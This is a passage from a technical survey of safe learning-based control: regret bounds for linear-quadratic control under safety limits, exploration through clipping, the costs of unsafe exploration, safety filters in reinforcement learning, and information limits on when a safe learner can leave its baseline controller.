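*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control…* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) proves √T regret for systems with several states and inputs. The learner starts with a stable linear controller that satisfies the limits with some margin. Each limit must hold with probability at least 1 - p at every step.

With Gaussian noise, a limit of this kind becomes a limit on variance. If the state has mean zero and must stay below 1.5 with probability 99%, its standard deviation must be at most 1.5/2.33, or about 0.64. The algorithm therefore chooses a target *covariance matrix* and derives the controller from it. This matrix contains the variances of the states and inputs and the covariances between them. For one state x and one input u, the gain is the covariance of x and u divided by the variance of x. If feedback with this gain produces less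 than the target variance in u, the controller adds a random push to supply the rest.

The algorithm first drives the system with random noise for about √T steps. After that it works in phases, and a new phase starts whenever the determinant of the information matrix has doubled. At the start of each phase it does the following:

1. It estimates the dynamics by least squares, leaving out roughly the last log T steps. The current controller then does not depend on the most recent noise, which keeps the state Gaussian given the earlier data.
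2. It finds the cheapest covariance matrix that satisfies the limits and that the system could maintain under some plausible model. This choice is optimistic, because it gives uncertain directions the benefit of the doubt.
3. It mixes this matrix with the one for the known safe controller, using as much of the optimistic matrix as a pessimistic safety check allows.

During the phase, the target moves towards the new matrix by a fraction of about 1/√T per step, so that the actual covariance can keep up.

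The optimistic choice leads the controller to act in directions where the model is uncertain, and the resulting data reduce that uncertainty. Hutchinson and colleagues show that the total performance lost by mixing in the safe controller therefore grows only as √T. They leave open whether plain certainty equivalence with simple perturbations can also achieve this rate in several dimensions under safety limits.

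Their safety guarantee is weaker than that of the earlier methods for several dimensions. With p = 1%, a run of 10,000 steps could violate a limit about 100 times. For a single limit, using the union bound to keep the chance of any violation during the run below 1% would require p to be one in a million. But the constant in the regret bound and the minimum length of the run both grow with 1/p, so for small p the theorem applies only to very long runs.

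### When the length of the run is unknown

Schiffer and Janson use T to set the length of the warm-up and the size of the perturbations in both of their algorithms, so T must be known in advance. They expect similar results when T is unknown if the algorithm alternates between exploring and exploiting in periods of growing length. Li and colleagues do this with episodes that double in length. In each episode, they explore for a number of steps equal to the episode's length raised to the power 2/3.

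Doubling the episode length adds little regret because the last episodes account for most of the total. If every episode starts learning afresh and the run ends with a complete episode, the total regret is about 1.7 times that of a learner who knew T when regret grows as T^(2/3), and about 2.4 times when it grows as √T. Keeping the data from earlier episodes reduces these factors. The worst time for a run to end is just after an exploration period, because the learner has incurred the regret of exploring but has had no chance to use what it learned.

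A rough guess at T is often good enough. When the regret behaves like N + T/N, an engineer who overestimates T by a factor of four makes the warm-up twice as long as it should be, which raises the total regret by 25%. Underestimating T by the same factor halves the warm-up and also raises the regret by 25%.

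## When can the system be learned without added perturbations?

If a controller always applies u = -Kx, a learner cannot determine a and b separately from the data, because the input is a fixed multiple of the state. Any departure from this proportion helps to identify them. Random perturbations create such departures, but safety limits can too, because the controller has to deviate from -Kx near the edge of the safe region. Schiffer and Janson call the resulting information "free exploration", since safety requires these departures anyway. A learner can also do without perturbations if it already knows part of the dynamics, or if the best controller does not depend on the part it cannot learn.

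### How clipping reveals the dynamics

Suppose the safe region in the running example is |x| ≤ 1, so that the expected next state must stay between -0.5 and 0.5. The best unrestricted gain, 0.624, gives an expected next state of 0.588x, which exceeds 0.5 when x is above 0.85. Above that point, the truncated linear controller *clips* its input, replacing -0.624x with (0.5 - 0.9x)/0.5 to bring the expected next state to exactly 0.5. At x = 0.9, this changes the input from -0.56 to -0.62.

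The rival model a = 0.931, b = 0.55 agrees with the true model whenever the input is -0.624x. At x = 0.9 the input is clipped, and the true model predicts 0.500 while the rival predicts 0.497. Each clipped step therefore adds a little evidence against the rival. The clipped points (x, u) lie off the line that contains all the others, so some of the areas in the determinant of the information matrix are no longer zero. A limit on the input has the same effect, because a heater at full power no longer follows -Kx.

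Schiffer and Janson (2024) prove that after S clipped steps the estimation error is at most of order 1/√S, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that S grows in proportion to time if the noise is large enough. Specifically, they assume that, with some fixed probability p, a single noise value is at least the distance from the lower limit on the expected state to the point where clipping starts. The next state then passes that point with probability at least p, however low the expected state is. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a count can fall below its average, gives at least pt/8 clipped steps after t steps, with high probability. The error therefore falls like 1/√t without added perturbations.

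The exact point where the best controller would start clipping is unknown. With a slightly wrong estimate, the algorithm could choose a controller that stays just short of the limit, so clipping would provide no information. The algorithm therefore considers every model within the current error bound and uses the one whose best controller would start clipping earliest.

Gaussian noise always satisfies the condition when the limits are fixed, because it has no maximum. The uniform noise of the running example usually doesn't. With |x| ≤ 1, a single noise value would have to reach 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35, but the maximum is 0.5. To meet the condition, the safe region would have to be narrower than about |x| ≤ 0.68. At the edge of a region that narrow, no single input is safe under every model in the original square, so the learner would need better prior knowledge before it could start.

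### Large noise and small noise

The 2025 paper by Schiffer and Janson drops this condition for truncated linear controllers. After the warm-up of √T steps, when the error is about T^(-1/4), its algorithm uses the estimates to compare two states. One is the largest state that a safe system can reach, D + w_max, where D is the upper limit on the expected state and w_max is the largest possible noise. The other is the state at which the best unrestricted controller would reach the limit, D/(a - bK). The algorithm treats the noise as small if

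D + w_max - D/(a - bK) ≤ C T^(-1/4)

where C is constant apart from logarithms, and as large otherwise.

In the running example, with |x| ≤ 1.5, the two states are 1.5 and 1.70, so the noise is small, and the best controller never clips. With |x| ≤ 1, the states are 1.0 and 0.85, so the noise is large if the run is long enough. But at T = 10,000, T^(-1/4) is 0.1, and whether the noise counts as large depends on whether C is above or below 1.5. C comes from worst-case inequalities in the proof.

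When the noise is large, the state can reach the clipping point over several steps instead of in a single jump. At every step, either the controller clips or the state has a fixed chance of rising by a fixed amount. A few such rises in a row carry the state past the clipping point, so clipping still happens in a constant fraction of steps. That fraction can be very small, as the table shows for the running example with a gain of 0.624 and clipping at the true limit.

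| Safe region | Share of steps clipped | Random pushes that would reveal b equally well | Standard error of b after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 1.5 | None | None | Unlimited |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.0 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.56 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.7 | 34% | 0.07 | 0.042 |

With |x| ≤ 1, clipping provides exploration without added perturbations, but it gives the learner almost no information about b. After 10,000 steps, the standard error of b is more than five times the learner's original uncertainty of 0.1. The learner would need about 2.4 million steps of clipping to learn as much about b as it would from 1,000 random pushes of size 0.25. With |x| ≤ 0.7, clipping is informative, although still much less so than random pushes of size 0.25.

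### Why both cases reach √T

In the small-noise case, the algorithm uses the best unrestricted controller for its warm-up estimate until the end of the run. The squared error contributes about √T in total, and the safety corrections add no more than that because they are rare and small. They are rare because the clipping point is at most about T^(-1/4) below the largest reachable state, so the state passes it only if the noise falls in a band of about that width at the top of its range. The noise has a bounded density, so this happens with probability of order T^(-1/4). Each correction is also of order T^(-1/4), since the state can overshoot the clipping point by no more than the width of the band and the model error is equally small.

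In the large-noise case, the algorithm works in rounds that double in length and re-estimates the dynamics before each one. Each new estimate uses the information from clipping, so even a loss proportional to the estimation error adds up to only about √T. The warm-up adds another term of order √T in both cases.

In the large-noise case, expected regret might grow even more slowly than √T. Schiffer and Janson take their √T lower bound from problems without safety limits, so it does not rule this out when clipping is frequent.

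### Why the warm-up is still necessary

In the small-noise case, a and b can't be estimated separately from data after the warm-up, so the whole run depends on the estimate from the warm-up perturbations. The test for which case applies also needs that estimate.

Even when clipping is frequent, the algorithm needs a reasonably accurate model before it can rely on clipping. It limits each input to values that are safe under all remaining models, and if the error limit is too wide, there may be no such value. The proof also requires the cost to change only gradually with the model, which Schiffer and Janson establish for errors below 1/log⁴⁶T. Ignoring other constants and logarithms, an error of T^(-1/4) is that small only when T exceeds about 10⁵⁷⁴. The theorem therefore explains why two cases are enough in the long run, but it can't be used to determine how short a warm-up may be in practice.

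When the system has several state variables, one step may not be enough to bring the state back within its limits. Both papers leave open whether clipping gives the same rate in that case.

### When part of the dynamics is known

Natural noise can be enough to learn the system without added perturbations even when there are no safety limits and the controller never has to clip. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020) prove this in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* for two cases where the learner knows one of the two dynamics matrices. They assume Gaussian noise, a known stabilising controller, and known bounds on the dynamics and the cost.

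A learner that knows B but not A needs no further condition to learn the system without added perturbations. In the running example, the learner can find a - bK from feedback data with any gain K. If it knows that b = 0.5, it can then add 0.5K to get a. The algorithm runs the stabilising controller for a while without added noise, then uses certainty equivalence in phases that are each four times as long as the last. It stops using the estimated controllers if the system seems to be becoming unstable.

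The expected regret is at most of order log²T. It grows slowly because controlling the system also keeps improving the estimate. The loss at each step is proportional to the squared error, which falls like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T steps is about log T. In the running example with b known, the loss at step t is about 0.25/t, which adds up to about 2 over 10,000 steps. By comparison, the best warm-up with random pushes loses about 60, though with both parameters unknown.

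In the other situation, the learner knows A but not B. Cassel and colleagues again prove expected regret of order log²T, provided the optimal gain matrix K satisfies KKᵀ ⪰ μI for some constant μ > 0. This condition means every combination of inputs responds to the state by at least a minimum amount or, with one input and one state, that K is not zero. The learner does not need to know μ, but the regret bound grows as μ shrinks.

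The condition fails when the best controller barely uses an input, because the learner then gets almost no information about that input's effect. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is either h or -h, where h is small. The best gain is a small multiple of h with the same sign as b, and a gain with the wrong sign adds about h² to the regret at each step. To find the sign, the learner has to apply inputs whose squares add up to about 1/h², which adds about 1/h² to the regret. If h = T^(-1/4), the regret is about √T whether the learner finds the sign or uses the wrong one for all T steps. Cassel and colleagues prove that √T regret is unavoidable for some near-degenerate systems of this kind, even with one state, one input and a known value of a.

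### When the hidden part does not matter

If both matrices are uncertain, the question is whether the hidden differences between models affect the best controller. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, turns this into an exact condition. Start from a known nominal model and its best gain K. A change of ΔA and ΔB in the model is *invisible* if

ΔA - ΔB K = 0

because the system then behaves exactly as before under that gain. *Controller identifiability* holds if the derivative of the best gain is zero along every invisible direction.

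Liu assumes that the true model lies within a constant times T^(-1/4) of the nominal one, that the noise is independent with finite variance and a sufficiently smooth density, and that every input has a cost. The table gives the lowest possible worst-case expected regret under these assumptions.

| Condition at the nominal model | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| The best gain has zero derivative in every direction | Bounded |
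| Controller identifiability holds, but the best gain changes in some visible direction | Proportional to log T |
| Controller identifiability fails | Proportional to √T |

The running example fails the condition because data collected under the best gain cannot distinguish the true system from the rival models in Simchowitz and Foster's argument, which have a different best gain. This failure is typical, because Liu proves that when A is invertible, the condition holds only if data under optimal feedback identify every unknown parameter. With one state and both parameters unknown, the condition can therefore hold only when a = 0, since the best gain is then zero for every b.

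With more state variables, some changes to the model can't be detected from the data but don't affect the best controller. In one of Liu's examples, the first state variable has a = 0.6 and b = 1, and its best controller is u = -0.3x₁. The second variable is pure noise. If the model also adds s(0.3x₁ + u) to the next value of the second variable, where s is unknown, the best controller makes this term zero, so s can't be estimated from data collected with that controller. But any other input would make both variables harder to control, so the best controller is the same for every s.

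When the condition holds, Liu's algorithm estimates only the visible part of the model and reaches regret of order log T without added perturbations. It requires the nominal model, but not T or the noise distribution. At T = 10,000, T^(-1/4) is 0.1, the same as the uncertainty in a and b in the running example. A much longer run would require a more accurate nominal model.

### When inputs cost nothing

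*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) extends the condition to problems in which some or all inputs have no cost. The extended condition requires every invisible direction to be harmless, meaning that a small error along it does not raise the resulting controller's cost to second order.

Dropping u² from the cost in the running example makes the condition hold. The best gain becomes a/b = 1.8, which brings the expected next state to zero. The invisible changes now scale a and b by the same factor, as in the model (0.99, 0.55), and leave a/b unchanged, so the learner can find the best gain without learning a and b separately. This case is the exception to the √T lower bound of Simchowitz and Foster.

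For any fixed system that satisfies the condition, Vignola and colleagues prove expected regret of order log²T. Their algorithm still starts with random perturbations, but only for on the order of log T steps. These steps produce a first model accurate enough to stabilise the system, and their number grows with log T because the probability of failing to do so must be at most 1/T². The algorithm then uses certainty equivalence without added noise.

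When a system has several states, removing the input cost does not guarantee that the system can be learned without added perturbations. Vignola and colleagues construct a family of two-state systems in which an unknown number θ determines how the input affects the first variable. When θ = 0, the best input is always zero, which gives no information about θ, even though even a small nonzero θ would require a different controller. They prove a lower bound of order √T over this family, with or without an input cost. The bound's constants are small, and without an input cost it is positive only for runs longer than about 44 million steps.

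When the objective does not penalize inputs, the learner can do without added perturbations if it knows the directions in which inputs can move the state, even if it does not know how strongly they act. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the pole's length determines the direction, so measuring the pole is enough to find it. In 100 simulated runs of 700,000 steps on a linear model of this system, regret grew slowly for a learner that knew the direction and visibly faster for one that did not. The simulation used a warm-up of 2,000 steps because the theoretical constants were too conservative.

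These logarithmic rates apply only to expected regret. As Vignola and colleagues point out, chance alone makes regret vary by an amount of order √T, even under the best controller. In the running example, regret has a standard deviation of about 30 over 10,000 steps, so an expected regret of 2 would show up only in the average of many runs.

The logarithmic results also assume there is no safe region. A learner who knows b can still apply the same idea safely by running the baseline without pushes, estimating a - b, and adding b. After 1,000 steps, the standard error for a is 0.029, compared with 0.045 for a learner who does not know b and uses pushes of 0.25.

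## What is lost when exploration is unsafe?

A learner that ignored the safety limits could finish its warm-up much sooner. In the running example, raising the pushes from the safe limit of 0.25 to 0.8 would cut the warm-up to about a tenth of its length for the same accuracy in b. The total loss would fall by only 16%, so the gain is mostly time.

Unsafe exploration can violate safety constraints, end the experiment early and produce misleading data. If no baseline controller can bring the state back, the state may also keep growing.

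Pushes of 0.8 are just safe in the true system, but they are unsafe for half of the models in the square. The worst case is a = 1.0 and b = 0.4, where the state follows

x(t+1) = 0.6 x(t) + 0.32 φ(t) + w(t)

A positive push and the largest possible noise together add 0.82 to the state at each step. If both repeat for many steps, the state approaches 0.82/(1 - 0.6) = 2.05, well above the limit of 1.5. The table shows how the risk depends on the amplitude if this model is correct and the warm-up lasts until the standard error of b is 0.01.

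| Amplitude δ | Steps needed | Furthest the state can go | Chance of leaving the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13,333 | 1.50 | None |
| 0.35 | 6,803 | 1.60 | Under 0.01% |
| 0.50 | 3,333 | 1.75 | About 1% |
| 0.80 | 1,302 | 2.05 | About 70% |

At δ = 0.8, the state is outside the limit in only about 0.1% of steps, and by about 0.07 on average. In a heated room, this would mean a few slightly uncomfortable minutes. If the system were a drone and the limit a wall, about 70% of warm-ups would end in a collision.

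### When a violation ends the experiment

A crash also ends data collection. If the drone crashed at step 300 of the planned 1,302, the standard error of b would be 0.021 instead of 0.01. The larger loss is usually the rest of the run, because the learner has no working system left to run the better controller on.

Crashes can also distort the data. Suppose the state is 1.4 and the push is positive. The model above predicts a next state of 1.16, so any noise above 0.34 causes a crash. If the final step of each crashed run is missing from the log, the noise in the recorded steps from this state with this push averages -0.08 instead of zero, which biases the least-squares estimate of the dynamics.

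In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) faced a milder version of this problem when they tuned a four-legged robot's jump. A failed jump gave them no measurements beyond the fact that it had failed. Engineers often assign such failures a fixed penalty or use whatever data arrived before the fall, but choosing a sensible penalty takes expert knowledge. Marco and colleagues instead built a statistical model that combines measurements from successful jumps with the record of failures, and the robot learned to jump significantly higher than with manual tuning. They could let the robot fail because failure was "undesired but not catastrophic", and the robot could try again.

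When a failure can't be undone, the safety guarantee has to cover the whole run. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, point out that many methods limit only the probability of violating each constraint at each step. Their method plans movements that are safe for every model in a confidence set, so with high probability all constraints hold throughout the task, however long it takes. For example, a robot carrying an unknown payload first explores until it knows enough to reach its goal safely. Like the warm-up, the method needs a known controller that keeps the system safe at the start.

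### Data from outside the linear range

Larger pushes can also take the system into conditions where the linear model is wrong. Suppose the motor in the running example responds less per unit of command as commands get larger, so that an input u moves the state by 0.5u - 0.04u³ instead of 0.5u. A command of 0.5 loses 2% of its effect, and a command of 2 loses 32%.

A long warm-up with pushes of 0.25 gives estimates of about a = 0.90 and b = 0.48, close to the values that hold near the target. With pushes of 0.8, the estimates are about 0.94 and 0.44, and the error in b is six times the standard error of 0.01 that the learner was aiming for. More data would not reduce this error, and the standard error does not account for it because its formula assumes that the system is linear.

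Linear models fail in this way on more realistic systems. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) used a linear quadratic regulator to control a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They attribute the drone's relatively large path-following errors to the linear approximation, especially during aggressive manoeuvres. Their experiment used a known model, so it shows the error in prediction but not the resulting bias in estimation.

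### Learning without a stabilising controller

The losses described so far are for systems with a baseline that brings the state back after an excursion. Without one, an unstable system can leave its limits before the learner has enough data to control it. If a were 1.2 and the input zero, a state of 0.5 would pass 1.5 within seven steps even without noise.

*Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020) studies a learner that has no stabilising controller and cannot reset the system. The algorithm applies a large pulse to one input, then sets all inputs to zero for several steps while it records the response, and repeats this for each input. Every pulse must be large enough to far outweigh the noise and the lingering effects of earlier pulses. The algorithm then uses the responses to estimate the system and compute a stabilising controller, brings the state back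 down with that controller, and continues with an existing learning method.

Let L be a measure of the system's size that includes the numbers of states and inputs, the strength of the dynamics and the difficulty of steering the state. Chen and Hazan bound the regret by

2^(O(L log L)) + T^(2/3)

leaving out logarithms and factors polynomial in L from the second term. For quadratic costs, √T replaces T^(2/3). The first term is the start-up cost, which grows exponentially with the dimension. The constants in the proof are extreme even for small systems. In the running example they call for a first pulse of about 5 × 10²⁰. A one-state system needs nothing like this in practice, but some exponential cost is unavoidable in high dimensions.

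Chen and Hazan prove this with a noise-free system of d state variables, x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t), which starts at distance 1 from the target. They draw the entries of A at random with variance 40/d. A controller that knew A would apply u = -Ax, which brings the state to zero in one step at a total cost of about 41.

A learner can find out how A acts only in the directions of states and inputs that have already occurred. Each step adds at most two new directions, so after d/8 steps A is still unknown in most directions. The unknown part of A moves the state unpredictably, and the learner cannot choose an input that cancels this movement. With high probability, the squared size of the unpredictable part of the state at least doubles at each step. The total cost after d/8 steps is then at least 2^(d/8 - 1), which is about 524,000 for d = 160 state variables.

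This makes a stabilising baseline very valuable in large systems. Once Chen and Hazan's algorithm has one, its remaining regret depends only polynomially on L. They left open whether a learner without a baseline could achieve the same regret with inputs that do not grow exponentially.

### Why regret bounds miss these losses

The start-up cost does not depend on the run length T, so it counts as a constant in a regret bound. Its contribution to the average cost per step approaches zero as T grows, even if the state became large enough during start-up to destroy any real machine.

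Small violations also add little to regret, because the quadratic cost has no jump at the safety limit. Under the baseline without a push, a step at x = 1.49 has a cost of 4.44 and a step at x = 1.51 has a cost of 4.56. In the 1,302-step warm-up with pushes of 0.8, if a = 1.0 and b = 0.4, the state is outside the limit for 1.5 steps on average. These steps account for about 0.5% of the quadratic cost, whether the limit marks the start of mild discomfort or the position of a wall.

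Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, trace the problem to the assumption in nearly all regret guarantees that a learner can recover from any error. But a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The linear model in the running example has no equivalent of a crash, and every excursion in it is temporary. From x = 2.05, for instance, the baseline brings the state to 0.74 in two steps, ignoring noise, even in the worst case.

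*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) examines the same assumption in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. If rewards are bounded, a single bad action can add only a limited amount to regret, so an algorithm can reasonably try every action. It needs to be cautious if one action can do unlimited harm.

One alternative is to change what the learner maximises. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and maximises the product of these payoffs instead of their sum. If the chance is 99.9% in each of 1,000 rounds, the sum is 999 out of a possible 1,000, but the product, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, is about 37%.

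Researchers have shown that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, the learner can ask less and less often while its regret approaches zero. During the warm-up, a safe baseline plays a similar role to the mentor by giving the learner a safe action in every state it can reach. In constrained control, researchers instead prove a safety guarantee separately from the regret bound.

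### Counting violations in experiments

Several groups have counted violations directly, mostly in simulations of *reinforcement learning*, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. Yuan and colleagues built a set of simulated systems for this purpose and compared four controllers on balancing a pole on a moving cart. They measured the share of time each controller spent outside its limits after different amounts of training.

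Two of the controllers started from a model whose parameters were badly overestimated. One planned ahead with a learned correction to the model and tightened limits, and the other used a *safety filter*, which changes a proposed input as little as possible to keep the state safe. Both needed far less data to reduce violations than a reinforcement learner that had to learn its safety layer without a model. After training, all three performed similarly. A reinforcement learner without protection also learned to violate the limits less often, but it did not match the two model-based controllers.

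Counts of safety violations during training are more relevant to unsafe exploration. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a safety filter with two methods that penalize violations, using a simulated drone that must follow a path in a vertical plane.

| Safety measure | Violations per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|
| Safety filter | 5.7 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 13.8 |
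| Penalty adjusted during training | 24.5 |

The filter covered only some of the limits. After training, no episode on the six control tasks violated a covered limit, but the system still violated some limits on speed, angle and rate of turning that had no filter. The penalty methods ended with no violations of those limits because their penalty covered every limit. On a drone that moved in three dimensions, the filtered learner violated limits during training about as often as a learner with no protection, again because some limits had no filter.

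A filter that covers all the limits can do better. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter with strict guarantees prevented all violations during training in two tasks, each run with five random seeds. Without the filter, the same learning algorithm violated the limits, though less often as it improved. The filter did not worsen final performance, consistent with the paper's theorem for filters that permit enough safe behaviour.

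*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) shows how often such a filter may have to intervene. Partly trained controllers flew a drone through two unfamiliar mazes while they were still learning. About two thirds of the accelerations they output exceeded the limit, but the safety layer corrected every one that did before the drone applied it.

The layer also affected what the controllers learned. In a separate test on six mazes, the controllers trained with the smallest data set reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights when the layer was active during training, compared with 60 when it was added afterwards. With more training data, adding it afterwards worked better.

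These experiments support building safety into exploration instead of relying on penalties. However, none of them tests the random-sign warm-up, and their learners start out knowing much less than an engineer with a safe baseline. We can therefore infer little from their results about how often unsafe perturbations would cause violations in a linear system.

### The case for soft limits

Many violations do little harm and can be reversed, and a strict limit can then slow learning more than the added safety justifies. In the running example, accepting states up to 1.6 instead of 1.5 would raise the largest safe push from 0.25 to 0.35 and almost halve the warm-up. With pushes of 0.5, the warm-up would take a quarter of the time, with about a 1% chance of leaving the safe region in the worst case, which is a reasonable risk if the state is a room's temperature.

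Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, make this argument for vapour compression systems, which are used in air conditioning. The compressor's discharge temperature may slightly and briefly exceed its limit, but large violations can damage the equipment. Their method tunes the controller's settings over a series of trials. The engineer chooses a function that assigns a penalty to a violation of any size, and sets a budget for the total penalty. With high probability, each trial uses no more than a chosen fraction of the remaining budget. If that probability is 99.9% per trial, the chance of staying within budget over 50 trials is at least 95%.

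A violation budget of zero forbids all violations, while under an unlimited budget they matter only in the final choice of settings. Xu and colleagues argue that a budget in between speeds up learning and helps the search avoid getting stuck at a poor solution. They tested this on a detailed simulation of an industrial system. The budget also limits the size of violations, which a cap on the number of failures would not.

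Safety limits that look strict are sometimes soft in practice. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware. Methods described as safe usually rely on a confidence interval around the predicted result of each trial, and most applications set its width to two or three standard deviations. This often invalidates the theoretical safety guarantee, although the behaviour may still be cautious. One cited study reported safety violations caused by wrong settings in its statistical model.

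How well a soft limit works depends on how well the engineer knows what happens beyond it. If damage rises gradually, as with a warm compressor, a budget can describe it. If damage jumps at a threshold, the engineer needs a hard limit there, but can still set a soft limit some distance before it.

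## When do the safety limits prevent learning?

In the running example, a learner who wants a more accurate model can extend the warm-up. The baseline pulls the state back after every push, so ten thousand pushes are as safe as one. On other systems, each experiment permanently uses up some of the safety margin. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves that a learner on such a system may never collect enough evidence to leave its cautious baseline, no matter how long it runs or which algorithm it uses.

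### Evidence has to come before commitment

Suppose the learner in the running example estimates that a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and applies the best gain for that model, 0.624. This is safe if the estimate is correct. But if the true values were a = 1.0 and b = 0.4, the same gain could take the state from 1.5 to 1.63, outside the safe region. Applying this gain at x = 1.5 therefore treats that second model as already ruled out.

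Saligrama compares a *target* model, under which a bolder controller would do better, with a *rival* model, under which that controller would be unsafe. *Commitment* is the first action after which the learner can no longer stay safe if the rival is true. Until then, the learner can still stay safe under both models.

Suppose the probability of a safety violation during the run must be at most η under every plausible model. If committing to the bolder controller always leads to a violation when the rival model is true, the learner may commit with probability at most η in that case. To benefit from the controller, it must also commit with high probability when the target model is true. It can do both only if its data clearly distinguish the two models.

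The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how well the data distinguish the target from the rival. It is the average, when the target is true, of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and its unit is the *nat*. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the data are under the target than under the rival. Five nats correspond to a ratio of about 150, while a risk of 10⁻⁸ requires a ratio of about 10⁸, or 18.4 nats.

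The *pre-commitment information*, I, is the largest divergence that any safe learner can collect before it commits. It excludes the observation that the committing action produces. That observation may settle which model is true, but the learner sees it only after acting, when no safe continuation remains under the rival model.

Let α be the highest probability of commitment that the safety requirement permits under the rival, and let p be the probability that the learner does not commit when the target is true. Whether the learner commits depends only on the record up to that point, so the two probabilities can't differ by more than the record allows. Unless p is already above 1 - α, this means

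p log(p/(1 - α)) + (1 - p) log((1 - p)/α) ≤ I

When α is tiny and I is modest, only a large p satisfies this inequality. A simpler but weaker consequence is

regret ≥ G(½e^(-I) - α) - ζ

where G is the performance that a learner can gain under the target only by committing, and ζ is a small correction for runs that violate the limits. If G grows in proportion to T while I stays bounded and α and ζ are negligible, regret grows in proportion to T for every safe algorithm. The argument does not require linear dynamics or Gaussian noise.

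### A budget that never recovers

Saligrama's main illustration is a device with a fixed heat budget d₀. At each step the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1, which earns a reward of u and uses θu² of the budget. The device is unsafe once its total use exceeds d₀. A healthy device has θ = 0 and never overheats, while a worn one has θ = 1. After each command, the controller observes θu plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

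A command of size u supplies θ²u²/(2σ²) nats for telling the two devices apart. It also uses θu² of the budget if the device is worn. Information and budget use both grow with u², so the learner cannot save budget by choosing larger or smaller commands. The total information available before commitment is at most

θd₀/(2σ²)

With d₀ = 10 and σ = 1, this is 5 nats. If the run lasts T = 10,000 steps and the permitted risk is T⁻², or 10⁻⁸, the learner needs about 18 nats. Running at full power throughout would produce 5,000 nats, but the eleventh command would overheat a worn device.

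A controller that knows the device is healthy earns 10,000. A learner that stays within the worn device's budget earns at most √(Td₀/θ), or about 316, by spreading small commands over the whole run. The difference, G, is about 9,684. The table shows how much of G a safe learner must lose on a healthy device.

| Calculation | Regret over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Simple bound, with ½e^(-I) | At least 33 |
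| Bound from the inequality for p | At least 6,700 |
| Best possible statistical test for these readings | At least 9,600 |

The simple bound proves that regret grows linearly but greatly understates how large the regret is. The second row follows from p ≥ 0.695. The third row uses the Gaussian distribution of the readings to show that even the best test that keeps the risk at 10⁻⁸ would let the learner commit in fewer than 1% of runs. A longer run makes committing harder, because the required evidence grows like 2 log T while the available evidence stays at 5 nats.

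Slight wear is harder to rule out than heavy wear. If the worn device had θ = 0.1, a cautious learner could earn up to 1,000, but only 0.5 nats would be available, and the bound in the second row would rise to about 8,700. If even the better device wears a little, both budgets are finite and knowing the truth helps less. G and the lower bound are then only of order √T.

The result depends heavily on how strict the safety requirement is. A learner that accepts a 1% chance of overheating a worn device can give ten full commands and then test the readings. It would commit on about 80% of healthy devices and earn about 8,000 on average. The theorem does not cover rules that limit the total amount of violation instead of its probability. Saligrama cites earlier work on a simpler decision problem, where a limit on total violation allows the exploration that a strict limit forbids.

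### Ways around the limit

No estimator can extract more than 5 nats from this device, but a different device or sensor can supply more. If the budget refills by 0.1 per step, the available information becomes 5 + 0.05t nats after t steps and passes 18.4 nats (ln 10⁸) after about 270 steps. The learner can then wait to commit until the data are 10⁸ times as likely under the healthy model as under the worn one. On a worn device, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 10⁸ is at most 10⁻⁸.

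A sensor that reads the remaining budget also lets the learner tell a worn device from a healthy one. One full command lowers a worn device's budget by 1 and leaves a healthy device's budget unchanged. This difference persists, so with σ = 1 each later reading adds half a nat of information even if the learner sends no more commands, and about 37 readings are enough.

A learner with limited information may still improve on the baseline. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of eight components drifts towards its limit, and the learner can inspect one component per step. After 36 steps, it must divide its protective effort among all the components it has not ruled out, and its output per step is lower when more components remain. Over 100,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps, the learner narrowed the list to 3.6 components on average. Its average reward was 0.39 per step, compared with 0.16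 for a controller that protected all eight components and 1 for a controller that knew which component was drifting.

An engineer can sometimes calculate the maximum information, I, before running anything. Suppose the system has no process noise, the Gaussian readings depend linearly on the inputs, and safety imposes a single quadratic budget. The maximum I is the budget multiplied by the largest ratio of information to budget use that any input can achieve. Saligrama proves that neither feedback nor randomisation can raise this maximum, so random signs have no advantage here. With several quadratic limits, a convex program gives an upper bound on I.

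### Linear systems with a hidden reserve

The same obstacle arises in linear systems with quadratic costs. Saligrama considers the state

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + w - p(t)

where w is now a known constant drift and p is an input that counteracts it. A second input, q, does not affect the state. One of the two inputs draws on a hidden reserve that must not run out, but the learner does not know which. It has a noisy reading of how much each step draws from the reserve.

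If q draws on the reserve, the learner can use p freely and cancel the drift. If p draws on it, the total of all values of p must stay below the initial reserve. Observing the state perfectly does not help the learner tell these cases apart, because p affects the state the same way in both. Only the noisy reading distinguishes them, and it is uninformative unless the learner uses an input that might be draining the reserve.

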